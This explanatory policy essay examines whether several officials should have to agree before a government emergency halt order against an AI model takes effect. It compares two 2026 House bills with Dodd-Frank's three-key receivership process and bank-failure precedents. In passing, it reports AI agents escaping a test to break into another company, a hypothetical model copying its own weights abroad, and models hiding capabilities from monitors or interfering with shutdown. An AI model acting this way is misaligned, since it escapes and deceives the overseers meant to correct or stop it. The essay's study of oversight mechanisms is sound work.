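# Requiring several officials to agree before an emergency AI halt takes effect

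## What an emergency halt power is and the two ways it can fail

An emergency halt power is a government's legal authority to make an AI company stop some or all of its work with a model at short notice, because officials believe that continuing risks a disaster. Officials use this power by issuing a halt order, which is a binding order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of an AI model. A statute that creates the power must specify who may issue the order and whether that person may act alone. Under a concurrence requirement, an order has no legal effect until every named official or body, or a set number of them, has agreed to it. Congress has set such requirements for closing failing financial firms and for emergency lending by the Federal Reserve. As of December 2026, it has not created an emergency halt power for AI models, with or without a concurrence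 requirement.

The word "halt" also has a broader meaning in AI policy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses it mainly for a coordinated worldwide stop to the advance of AI capabilities, which governments would enforce by tracking and limiting advanced chips. A halt order is much narrower. It names one company and one or a few of its models, and it is meant to end when the danger does. The closest everyday comparison is a product recall. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and the sponsor of one of the bills discussed below, makes this comparison in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), where he notes that US regulators already order contaminated food off the shelves and defective cars off the road. But a recall applies to goods already on the market, while a halt order can also apply to a model that nobody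 outside the company has used.

### What an order would stop

Development is mostly training, in which a company runs an enormous calculation on specialised chips, often for months, to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. An order during development stops the training run, and the public loses nothing it already had. Deployment means offering the finished model to outsiders through an app or an interface that other firms build into their own products. An order during deployment cuts off customers, including those who have come to depend on the model. In internal use, the company's own staff and automated agents write code with the model, test it and run research on it, sometimes long before its release.

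Which activity a halt order should stop depends on the source of the danger. Barnett and colleagues point out that once a dangerous system exists, limits on training matter less and a government has to restrict inference, the running of a finished model to produce output. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 differ in what they cover. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers development, deployment and internal use. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system only if the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so the power would not apply to a model that a company keeps for internal use.

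Both bills allow partial halts. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order against particular users, purposes or channels of access, and the AI Kill Switch Act lists the suspension of a single account alongside a complete shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, which lets investigators study what happened and lets the company restart the same model later. To prevent a company from resuming with a near copy under another name, the FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and to any later model that the company trains in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, unless the order says otherwise.

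### Who receives the order, and why hours can matter

The order goes to the developer, because the developer normally holds the weights and controls the computers that run them. Under both bills, the government sends a legal document and the company's own engineers shut the system down. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The Act would therefore require companies to maintain the technical means to do so, as well as to obey the order.

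An order to the developer works only while the developer controls the model. If thieves copy the weights, or the company publishes them, other people can run the model on other machines, and Barnett and colleagues judge that preventing its use then becomes very hard. This is the best reason for wanting a decision within hours, since an order signed in the evening can't stop a copy taken that afternoon. Speed also matters when a model is already acting on the internet, because it can enter more systems with each hour that passes. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company in July 2026 went unchecked for four days, according to an August article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

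The time before anyone decides counts too. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI argues for building such switches and imagines a developer who notices a serious problem in a competitor's system and needs hours, days or longer to reach someone who can shut it down. The example is hypothetical and comes from an advocate, but it is plausible that much of the available time would be gone before an official began considering a halt.

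Some dangers develop more slowly. Officials may have several days to consider halting a training run that has months to go and whose weights are well guarded. The case for acting quickly is strongest for models that outsiders can use or that act on their own, so any delay from requiring several officials to agree will do more harm in those cases.

### Wrongful halts and missed halts

A halt power can fail in two ways. A wrongful halt is one that officials order when there is no real emergency, either because they misread the evidence or because they want a pretext to punish a company, help its rival or win some other concession. A missed halt occurs when there is a real emergency and officials order no halt, or order it too late to prevent the harm, such as after the weights have gone or an attack has succeeded.

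Wrongful halts can do harm. When a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the people who lost access included defenders of computer networks. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, concluded that a measure meant to stop cyberattacks had ended up hurting those defenders. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which is sceptical of regulation, raises the broader worry that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and if each one can justify a shutdown, no AI company can count on keeping a product on the market.

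Both definitions depend on what counts as a "real emergency," which the two House bills define differently. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, explains this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a finding that an incident has already occurred. An incident can qualify without mass deaths, for example if a model has hidden a capability from the people monitoring it or interfered with an instruction to shut down. But an official who sees a disaster coming would have to wait until an incident occurs. Requiring a past incident guards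 against halts based on speculation, but it also makes some missed halts inevitable.

Even afterwards, the facts do not always settle whether a halt was wrongful. By the government's account, the June directive answered a real danger, because a flaw in the safeguards of one of Anthropic's models gave users a working cyber weapon. By Anthropic's account, the directive was a wrongful halt, because the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses that other companies' models could also find.

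### Keyholders and thresholds

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, October 2026) complains that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who can order a halt. A concurrence requirement divides that power among several officials or bodies. Each is called a keyholder, by analogy with a safe that opens only when several people turn their keys. The threshold is the number of keyholders who must agree, out of the total. With a threshold of two of three, any two can issue the order over the objection of the third. With three of three, each keyholder has a veto. With one of three, any keyholder can act alone, so there is no concurrence requirement.

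A hypothetical case shows what is at stake in choosing how many officials must agree. Suppose a statute lets the Secretary of Commerce halt a model alone. Late one Saturday, an outside tester reports that a company's model seems to be copying its own weights to servers abroad. The Secretary signs an order at ten, and the model is off by midnight. On Sunday, engineers establish that the traffic was a routine backup. Thousands of businesses have lost a service needlessly, and Congress, embarrassed, gives two more officials a vote and requires all three to agree before a halt.

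A year later the same report comes in. The Secretary agrees to a halt at once, but one of the new keyholders remembers the backup and first asks to see the server logs, which arrive at dawn. If the traffic is another backup, the request has prevented a wrongful halt. If the model really is copying itself, the copies are out of reach by dawn and the request has caused a missed halt. The request was sensible in either case, and at midnight the keyholder could not tell which was happening.

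That is why changing only the number of required signatures tends to make one failure rarer and the other more likely. Each added signature is another point at which an order can stop or stall, whether or not the order is justified. Better information can reduce both failures. A keyholder with good independent evidence will refuse mostly unjustified orders, and logs that reached all three offices within minutes would have prevented the failure on the second Saturday.

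Supporters of a halt power can have both worries. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wanted government to be able to block the deployment of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, but he also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." Requiring several officials to agree could be one such measure.

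### US law in December 2026

The question became practical in the summer of 2026. In June the Commerce Department used trade law to force two of the most capable models then available off the market, which showed that officials were willing to stop a model. In July AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems, the kind of incident that might require a halt.

No federal statute provides a dedicated power to halt a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. When the House bills appeared in July, Roll Call reported that Congress had left the field to state laws and general-purpose statutes. Trahan's office singles out the California, New York and Illinois laws as closest to the FRONTIER Act, and its summary lists them under transparency, audits and incident reporting. An executive order of June 2 arranged for the government to see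 certain frontier models before release but expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

Ten days later the Commerce Department took a different approach and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. That statute lets the department inform a company by private letter that a particular activity now needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The department had used such "is informed" letters fairly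 regularly, mainly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Rozenshtein found no earlier case in which the government had enforced export controls to govern access to an AI model.

Export law is poorly suited to emergency halts. It governs who may receive a controlled item, whereas a halt order has to govern what a company may do. The terms of the June order left Anthropic free to keep training the two models and to serve any American customer. Everyone lost access only because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time. The order's legal footing is also uncertain. Model weights are plainly technology that can be exported, but a customer who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives the weights, and it is far from clear that such use counts as an export. In January the House had thought it necessary to pass a separate bill, the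 Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote use by foreigners within the law. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from a professional body for privacy specialists, suggests that officials used export control because it was probably the only legal tool they had. The department lifted the controls later in June.

The government had used one other general power against the same company. In February the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a form of blacklisting that Rozenshtein considers legally dubious. The company was still contesting the designation in court in June. Such a designation affects the military's suppliers and contractors. It can greatly harm a company, but it does not require anyone to stop training or running a model.

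Neither House bill had passed by the end of November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it through before the session closed. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan had issued a revised outline of it on November 19 without new bill text. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would make its emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so an export-control letter could no longer serve that purpose.

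## Agreement told apart from advice, recommendation and silence

Both House bills involve more than one official in the decision to halt a model, but neither requires more than one to agree. The difference depends on short phrases such as "in consultation with", which are easy to mistake for a grant of joint power. The table lists, from weakest to strongest, the six main ways a statute can share a decision among officials or leave it with one official. The last column assumes that a court has the power to hear a challenge to the order.

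| Form of authority | What has to happen | Who can block the order | What a court could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole decision | One official signs | That official, by not signing | Limits on the power itself, such as whether evidence supports a required finding |
| Notice afterwards | The official signs, then informs another body | Only the signing official | At most, the duty to send the notice |
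| Consultation | The official hears a named adviser before deciding | Only the signing official | Whether a genuine consultation took place, but not whether the official followed the advice |
| Required recommendation | A named body recommends the order, then the official decides | The recommending body or the official | Whether the body made the recommendation |
| Non-disapproval | The official decides, and a second official states that he or she does not object | Either official, the second by objecting or by staying silent | Whether the second official made the statement |
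| Full concurrence | Every named official agrees | Any one of them | Whether each of them agreed and made any finding the statute demands |

### Where a voice becomes a veto

If a statute requires a body's recommendation for an order, that body can stop the order by doing nothing, whereas an adviser whom the decider only has to consult cannot stop it.

Courts can still enforce a duty to consult. A 2005 energy statute told the US Department of Energy to study congestion on the power grid in consultation with the affected states. The department then designated two large corridors for new transmission lines. In *California Wilderness Coalition v. Department of Energy* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states threw out the study and the designations, partly because the department had not properly consulted the states. The states still had no veto after the ruling, so the department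 could have consulted them, heard them all object, and designated the same corridors again. The ruling also came more than three years after the designations, and a ruling that late would do little for a company whose model had been off the market for a few weeks.

Under the Controlled Substances Act, the main US drug law, a recommendation can amount to a veto. Before the Attorney General can put a drug under permanent control, the health secretary must normally evaluate it and make a recommendation. If the secretary recommends against control, the Attorney General cannot impose it. To avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, however, the Attorney General can control a drug temporarily without the secretary's agreement, after notifying the secretary and considering any comments. A statute that requires an official to seek a recommendation but lets the official act against it creates a consultation,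 even if the statute uses a different term.

A second official can block an order by withholding concurrence or by disapproving it, but the two requirements differ in what that official has to vouch for. An official who concurs agrees that the order should be issued, and may also be required by statute to personally find that the danger is real. Under a non-disapproval rule, the second official can leave that judgement to the official who made it, and so should be able to answer faster. US securities law uses this rule for market-wide trading halts, where the Securities and Exchange Commission decides and the President has to report having no objection.

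An official's silence can count as refusal or as agreement. Under non-disapproval, a second official whom nobody can reach blocks the order. Under deemed approval, the same official has agreed to it once the deadline passes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also treats silence as agreement. A national authority that restricts or withdraws a risky AI system on its own market notifies the European Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. Three months is workable because the restriction is already in force. If officials had to agree before a halt began, the deadline would have to be within hours, and an official who was asleep for all of that time would have approved the halt without knowing about it.

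### One decider and two advisers in the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, determines whether a covered incident has occurred and may then order the company to act. The Secretary must make that determination "in consultation with" the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill requires only the Secretary's agreement, because those two officials only advise and the agency head is the Secretary's subordinate.

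The duty to consult is also limited to the question of whether an incident has occurred. The Secretary alone chooses the response, which must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Both advisers might agree that a model had hidden a capability from its monitors but think that suspending one customer's account was enough. The Secretary could still order a complete shutdown, and the company would have to argue in court that the order was disproportionate.

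Even the question on which the Secretary must consult can be hard to answer. An occurrence does not count if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Yet the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to that incident. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether an escape from a test is still part of the test. If they did, the Homeland Security Secretary's view would prevail over those of the other two unless a court later rejected it.

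Some press accounts wrongly present the two advisers as decision-makers. In *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, on the legal information site FindLaw, Yona first correctly describes the Secretary's authority as one to use in consultation with others, but later gives all three officials the power to shut down or slow a model. A Washington Times story, carried by the Washington radio station WMAL as *Lawmakers Propose AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is less precise and describes the department as ordering shutdowns "with" the other two. Rozen's Reuters report, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026), places the power with homeland security officials, as the bill does.

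Under the bill's text, the Homeland Security Secretary decides whether to order a halt, and the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence only advise. The Commerce Secretary can urge a halt but not order one, and a signed order stays in force even if both advisers object. The mistaken wording could suggest that any of the three officials could order a halt alone, or that all three must agree, which would let the Director of National Intelligence block a halt the other two wanted. A legislator who believes the bill already contains a three-way check has no reason to ask for one.

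Advisers of this rank have an informal veto, but only if there is time to use it. A Commerce Secretary who thinks a halt is a mistake can take the objection to the President, who can tell the Homeland Security Secretary to hold off. The bill sets no deadline for the advisers to respond, prescribes no form for their views and makes no exception for an adviser who can't be reached. A careful government lawyer might want both advisers' opinions on file before the Homeland Security Secretary signs. Consultation would then cause some of the delay that a concurrence requirement causes, without giving anyone a legal power to refuse.

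A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force while the request is pending, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the silence as a refusal. The Secretary has no duty to consult the advisers about the request. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It could argue there that the Secretary never consulted the advisers. Proof that they had objected would help less, since it would bear only on whether the decision was reasonable. The company might also struggle to find out what the advisers thought, because the bill requires a report to Congress on the Secretary's determination, the actions ordered and the company concerned, but does not require the report to include the advisers' views.

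### The FRONTIER Act's express rule against a veto

Section 8(b) of the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. It gives final authority to the Secretary and provides that the duty to consult does not make the power conditional on "the concurrence of the Under Secretary." Without that clause, a halted company might argue that a duty to consult implies a duty to obtain agreement.

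The Secretary would have to consult at more stages than under Lieu's bill: before a provisional order, before the full finding that supports a final order, and when deciding whether to lift either. But the adviser, the Under Secretary, is a subordinate whom the Secretary appoints, and no other department has a formal role. The Under Secretary would contribute knowledge, because that office would write the rules for companies' safety plans, license the outside organisations that assess the largest developers and receive their reports. If Congress rewrote section 8(b) to require the Under Secretary's agreement, a second official would have to sign the order, but this would add little independence because the Secretary would have chosen that official.

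The bill relies on written reasons instead. For a final order, the Secretary must state in writing the facts and principal reasons behind the finding. If the Secretary has published relevant technical methods, the statement must include an assessment that applies them. The Secretary must also send Congress a copy of any order within three days. This is simply notice after the fact. The committees can summon the Secretary and criticise the decision, but the bill gives them no power to reverse it.

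A company's ability to enforce the duty to consult depends on the kind of order. Except on constitutional claims, courts may not review a provisional order until a final order follows. A Secretary who issued a provisional order without consulting the Under Secretary would be breaking the law, but if the order lapsed without a final order, the company might never get a ruling. The FRONTIER Act also makes restrictions imposed outside its procedure unenforceable. A company could try to rely on that, but the bar on reviewing provisional orders would probably defeat the attempt. The federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or otherwise contrary to law, and a failure to consult would be a reasonable ground for doing so.

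The company can also apply for a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for a provisional order. A hearing officer may conduct it, but the Secretary picks the officer and makes the final decision. The Secretary therefore issues the order, rules on the company's objection to it and decides whether to renew it.

### Progress of the two bills

The July wording on who decides was still the only wording at the end of November 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, three from each party, and records that the House referred it to the science committee and to Energy and Commerce. One sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in August for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted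 new language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach. Trahan promised in her November announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, that full text would follow her revised outline. That text could still change section 8(b).

The AI Kill Switch Act's prospects improved, at least for the next Congress, when House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18. Broadband Breakfast notes that from January he will be part of the leadership that sets the agenda of a Democratic House, so he will be well placed to reintroduce the bill if it lapses.

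### The case for a single decider

Both bills follow an old argument, whose classic statement is Alexander Hamilton's Federalist No. 70, a 1788 essay defending the proposed Constitution's choice of one President over an executive council. Part of his argument was that one person acts with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch", whereas the members of a divided executive may quarrel and frustrate important measures "in the most critical emergencies of the state." He thought disagreement was useful in a legislature, where haste usually does more harm than good, but saw no benefit to offset its harm once the task was to act. He also observed that people often oppose a measure merely because they had no part in planning it, as agencies that each consider AI their own territory might.

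Hamilton also argued that a plural executive tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each member can blame the others and the public cannot tell whom to punish. After a wrongful halt under a three-signature rule, every signatory could claim to have relied on the other two. Blame for a missed halt would be even harder to assign, because the official who wanted to act would blame the one who refused, who would blame the one who sent the evidence late. When a single Secretary decides, that Secretary is responsible for both wrongful and missed halts.

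The argument about blame is a weaker defence of the two bills than it looks, because Hamilton was as critical of advice as of joint decision. He wrote that a council attached to a responsible chief was generally "a clog upon his good intentions" and almost always "a cloak to his faults." A Homeland Security Secretary who has consulted two senior colleagues can use the consultation to deflect blame, and the public has no record of what they advised. A concurrence requirement can leave a better record if the statute makes each official sign a yes or a no, with the time and the reasons. The record would then show who blocked an order or let it through. Hamilton was also defending a President who would have to answer to the country at elections, which a cabinet secretary does not face.

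Hamilton accepted shared power in some cases. In Federalist No. 76 he defended the rule that the Senate must consent to the President's appointments, calling it "an excellent check upon a spirit of favoritism." Amodei also feared favouritism when he asked for safeguards around a power to block AI models. But a halt sometimes has to take effect overnight, without the weeks of delay that are acceptable for an appointment.

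Speed is therefore the better argument for letting one official decide alone, though it is weaker when a danger develops slowly. It is also much weaker once the model is off, because officials then have time to ask others whether to keep it off.

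## The three-key determination for failing financial firms

Congress faced the same choice when it wrote a law for the sudden collapse of large financial firms after the 2008 financial crisis, and it required several officials to agree. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the government put a failing company into receivership if its bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and closes failed banks, then takes control of the company, dismisses the managers responsible and winds up or sells the business. The Treasury Secretary decides whether to use receivership, but only after two other bodies have recommended it in writing. Regulators call this the "three keys process".

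The Obama administration proposed the arrangement in 2009. The plan in its fact sheet, *Providing The Government With Tools To Effectively Manage Financial Crises*, would have required the Treasury to make three findings. The law Congress passed requires seven and sends the matter to a court if the company objects.

### Two recommendations and one decision

The procedure begins with the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board. Under section 5383 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Systemic risk determination*, both boards must consider whether to recommend a takeover if the Treasury Secretary asks, and they can also raise the matter themselves. They can decline to recommend one, and the section gives them no deadline. Two-thirds of each board's members must vote for a recommendation.

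The written recommendation has eight parts. It must evaluate whether the company is in default or in danger of it, and whether it meets the statute's definition of a financial company. It must describe how a default would affect the country's financial stability and, separately, low-income, minority or underserved communities. It must also cover how a takeover would affect creditors, shareholders and others in the market, how likely a private rescue is, why ordinary bankruptcy would not be appropriate, and what action the boards want the government to take. Most of these parts call for an evaluation or a description, so the boards can state their doubts and still recommend a takeover.

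The Secretary has to reach firm conclusions. In consultation with the President, he or she must determine that:

1. the company is in default or in danger of default;
2. its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm US financial stability;
3. no viable private alternative would prevent the default;
4. the effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given what the takeover would do for financial stability;
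5. the takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account its cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging reckless behaviour;
6. a federal regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that such an order can turn into shares;
7. the company meets the statutory definition.

Under the statute, the Secretary "shall" go ahead if he or she makes all seven findings. The Secretary's discretion therefore lies in the findings, several of which depend heavily on judgement. The President has only an advisory role under the statute, although few Secretaries would act against the President's wishes.

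The first finding allows officials to act before a collapse. A company is in danger of default if, for example, it is likely to file for bankruptcy soon or to suffer losses that will use up substantially all its capital. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require an incident to have already occurred. But officials forecasting a bank's failure can start from its accounts, and no comparable figures exist for the danger from an AI model.

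Congress gave the second key to a different body for some companies. If the company, or its largest US subsidiary, is a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for itself and its customers), the Securities and Exchange Commission takes the FDIC's place and must agree by a two-thirds vote of its members. If it is an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve. In both cases the Federal Reserve still votes, but the FDIC need only be consulted. The Federal Insurance Office is part of the Treasury, so two of the three agreements for an insurer come from the same department.

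An AI law could similarly choose the second keyholder by the type of danger, with a health agency for biological weapons and a cybersecurity agency for hacking. The choice is easy under the financial statute, which identifies the largest subsidiary by total assets at the end of the previous calendar quarter. But if a model could help with both kinds of attack, neither agency would be the clear choice, and officials could spend hours arguing over whose agreement they needed.

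### Counting the votes

The statute requires two-thirds of the members "then serving", so a vacancy can change the number of votes needed. The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats. The FDIC's board has five, two of which are held by the heads of other agencies (the Comptroller of the Currency and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau). The table shows the votes needed, rounded up to whole numbers, and leaves aside any separate quorum rule.

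| Members then serving | Votes needed | Members who can block by not voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With both boards full, a takeover needs the votes of five Federal Reserve governors and four FDIC directors, plus the Secretary's agreement, ten people in all. Three governors, two FDIC directors or the Secretary alone can block it. If the Federal Reserve has one vacancy and the FDIC's board has two, seven people are enough. A vacancy does not always reduce the number of votes needed. Boards of six and five both need four votes, so the smaller board is easier to block.

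The number of votes required depends on how many directors are serving, including any who are absent. If nobody can reach two of the FDIC's five directors on the night of a crisis, the other three are one vote short even if they all vote yes. If those two had resigned the week before, two votes out of three would have been enough. A law on AI halts that copied this formula would need to name deputies who could vote in a member's place, since its emergencies might well begin at night. It would also have to consider that emptying seats reduces the number of people who must agree.

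### When the company does not consent

Under section 5382 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the Secretary notifies the company after making the determination. If its directors consent or acquiesce, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without going to court. Otherwise, the Secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington for permission.

The Secretary files the petition under seal with the recommendation and all relevant findings, and the court holds a confidential hearing where the company can object. The case is kept secret because depositors and lenders who heard of it would rush to withdraw their money. Anyone who recklessly reveals it faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

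The judge may consider only two of the seven findings: that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that it is a financial company under the statute. The judge decides whether those findings are "arbitrary and capricious", a lenient standard under which the Secretary needs a reasoned basis but not the judge's agreement. The judge does not review the Secretary's view that the company's failure would harm the financial system. The statute also does not require the judge to check the boards' votes, although the recommendation is among the papers.

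The case can then go one of three ways:

- If the findings pass the test, the court must immediately authorise the Secretary to appoint the FDIC.
- If either finding fails, the court must immediately give written reasons, and the Secretary can amend the petition and file it again.
- If the court has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, the law itself grants it. The Secretary must then appoint the FDIC, and the liquidation begins automatically.

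The petition is deemed approved unless the judge rules against it within 24 hours, so one that reached the court at six on a Friday evening could succeed by six on Saturday without a ruling. The company can appeal within 30 days, but the higher courts consider the same two questions, and no court may suspend the takeover in the meantime. By the time a company won its appeal, the FDIC might already have sold much of the business.

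Opinions differ on whether this is enough protection. The U.S. Treasury's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018) said that Title II gave officials "far too much unchecked administrative discretion", even though the Treasury Secretary holds one of the keys. It recommended keeping the power for extraordinary cases but letting the judge review all seven findings. It also suggested that Congress consider replacing the 24-hour hearing with a fuller one after the takeover, or having the appeal court examine the case afresh. The International Monetary Fund, in its *Review of the Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes* (2015), was more concerned with speed. It found that the court procedures did not hinder timely action, but it wanted the statute to make clearer that officials could step in early enough.

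The court step would suit an AI halt less well. A company facing receivership gets its hearing before the government acts, while both House bills would let an order bind a company before a court heard its challenge. Waiting up to 24 hours for a judge would be far too long if a model were copying itself to other machines.

### A power that nobody has used

No Treasury Secretary has used Title II. When the FDIC published its plans for a Title II resolution in April 2024, its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, acknowledged that the agency had not yet carried out such a resolution for one of the largest US banks. He said that until it succeeded, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

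The bank failures of 2023 included one possible case for using Title II. FDIC officials thought it could have applied to the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank if the parent's bankruptcy had threatened financial stability, according to *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The parent went through ordinary bankruptcy instead. Title II does not cover insured banks themselves, and the other two large American banks that failed that spring, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, had no parent company.

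Still, the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) expresses confidence that the agencies can make the three-key determination "as swiftly as necessary". It cites an older rule for failed banks, which requires the same three agreements and which officials have used quickly.

### The systemic risk exception for banks

Since 1991, the FDIC has had to handle each failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. It insures deposits up to $250,000 and may not protect larger ones if that would add to the fund's losses. The systemic risk exception lets it set aside this least-cost rule. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend this by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must determine that following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the FDIC's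 help would reduce the harm. These two findings are easier to prepare over a weekend than the seven that Title II requires, and an unwilling company does not get Title II's 24-hour hearing to contest them.

Officials have invoked the exception six times, five of them in 2008 and 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In three of those cases, including the first, the help they approved never took effect.

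The press has sometimes overstated how many approvals the exception needs, as it did with the AI Kill Switch Act. *GAO Questions Systemic Risk Exception*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, listed the President among those who must approve. The President must be consulted but has no formal veto.

### Wachovia, September 2008

The first case began on Thursday 25 September 2008, when Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, failed. The same day, two large firms refused to lend overnight to Wachovia, the country's fourth-largest bank, according to an FDIC timeline. The agencies spent the weekend looking for a buyer for Wachovia. Robert Steel, Wachovia's chief executive, later testified that FDIC chairman Sheila Bair had directed the bank into talks with Citigroup, the Associated Press reported.

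By Monday 29 September, Citigroup had agreed to buy Wachovia if the government shared the risk. The FDIC and Federal Reserve boards recommended the systemic risk exception, and the Treasury Secretary approved it that day. The FDIC was to guarantee part of a $312 billion pool of Wachovia's assets. American Banker's *Wachovia Deal Forces FDIC to Use Systemic Tool* reported that Citigroup would bear the first $42 billion of losses and give the FDIC $12 billion in preferred stock and warrants.

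Bair was the reluctant keyholder. According to the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, she told her board that she was not completely comfortable with the decision but had gone along with it because of her colleagues' views and because the statute gave several decision-makers a say. This resembles Hamilton's complaint about shared power, since she doubted the case but relied on others having a say too. But she also thought Wachovia was too fragile for the government to do nothing, and if she had refused, her agency would have had to handle the bank's failure.

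American Banker's *Fed Believed Wachovia Failure Would Deepen Crisis* covers testimony that Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve's general counsel, prepared for the commission. Alvarez explained that seizing and liquidating Wachovia would have cost the insurance fund the least, but regulators expected it to worsen the financial crisis and damage an already weak economy.

The agencies had done little to prepare for this decision. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, asked regulators whether they had examined the risk to the wider system before Saturday 27 September. American Banker's *FCIC Challenges Official View of Wachovia's Downfall, Aftermath* reported that they admitted to failings, including a lack of data. Alvarez and an FDIC official said that their agencies had lacked the legal authority to check banks for risks to the whole system. The keyholders were still able to agree within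 four days, but they had to gather much of their evidence during the crisis.

The FDIC then dropped the Citigroup deal because Wells Fargo offered to buy Wachovia without any government help, so the guarantee turned out to be unnecessary. That does not make Monday's decision a mistake, since Wells Fargo had not yet made that offer. But it shows that three bodies can all agree to an emergency measure that later proves avoidable.

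### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, March 2023

The best record of the procedure comes from the weekend of 10 to 12 March 2023. On Friday, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. About 88 per cent of the bank's deposits had been uninsured at the end of 2022. That Friday, withdrawals at First Republic also reached about $25 billion, and Signature Bank was losing deposits fast.

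The three agencies gathered evidence together. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve collected up-to-date figures on withdrawals from banks they supervised, and Treasury staff talked to asset managers and venture capital firms. Staff also briefed Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen throughout the weekend. The Treasury learned from the other agencies that more banks were facing runs. The FDIC's lawyers sent draft papers to senior staff at the Treasury and other agencies and revised them in response. The process took roughly two days.

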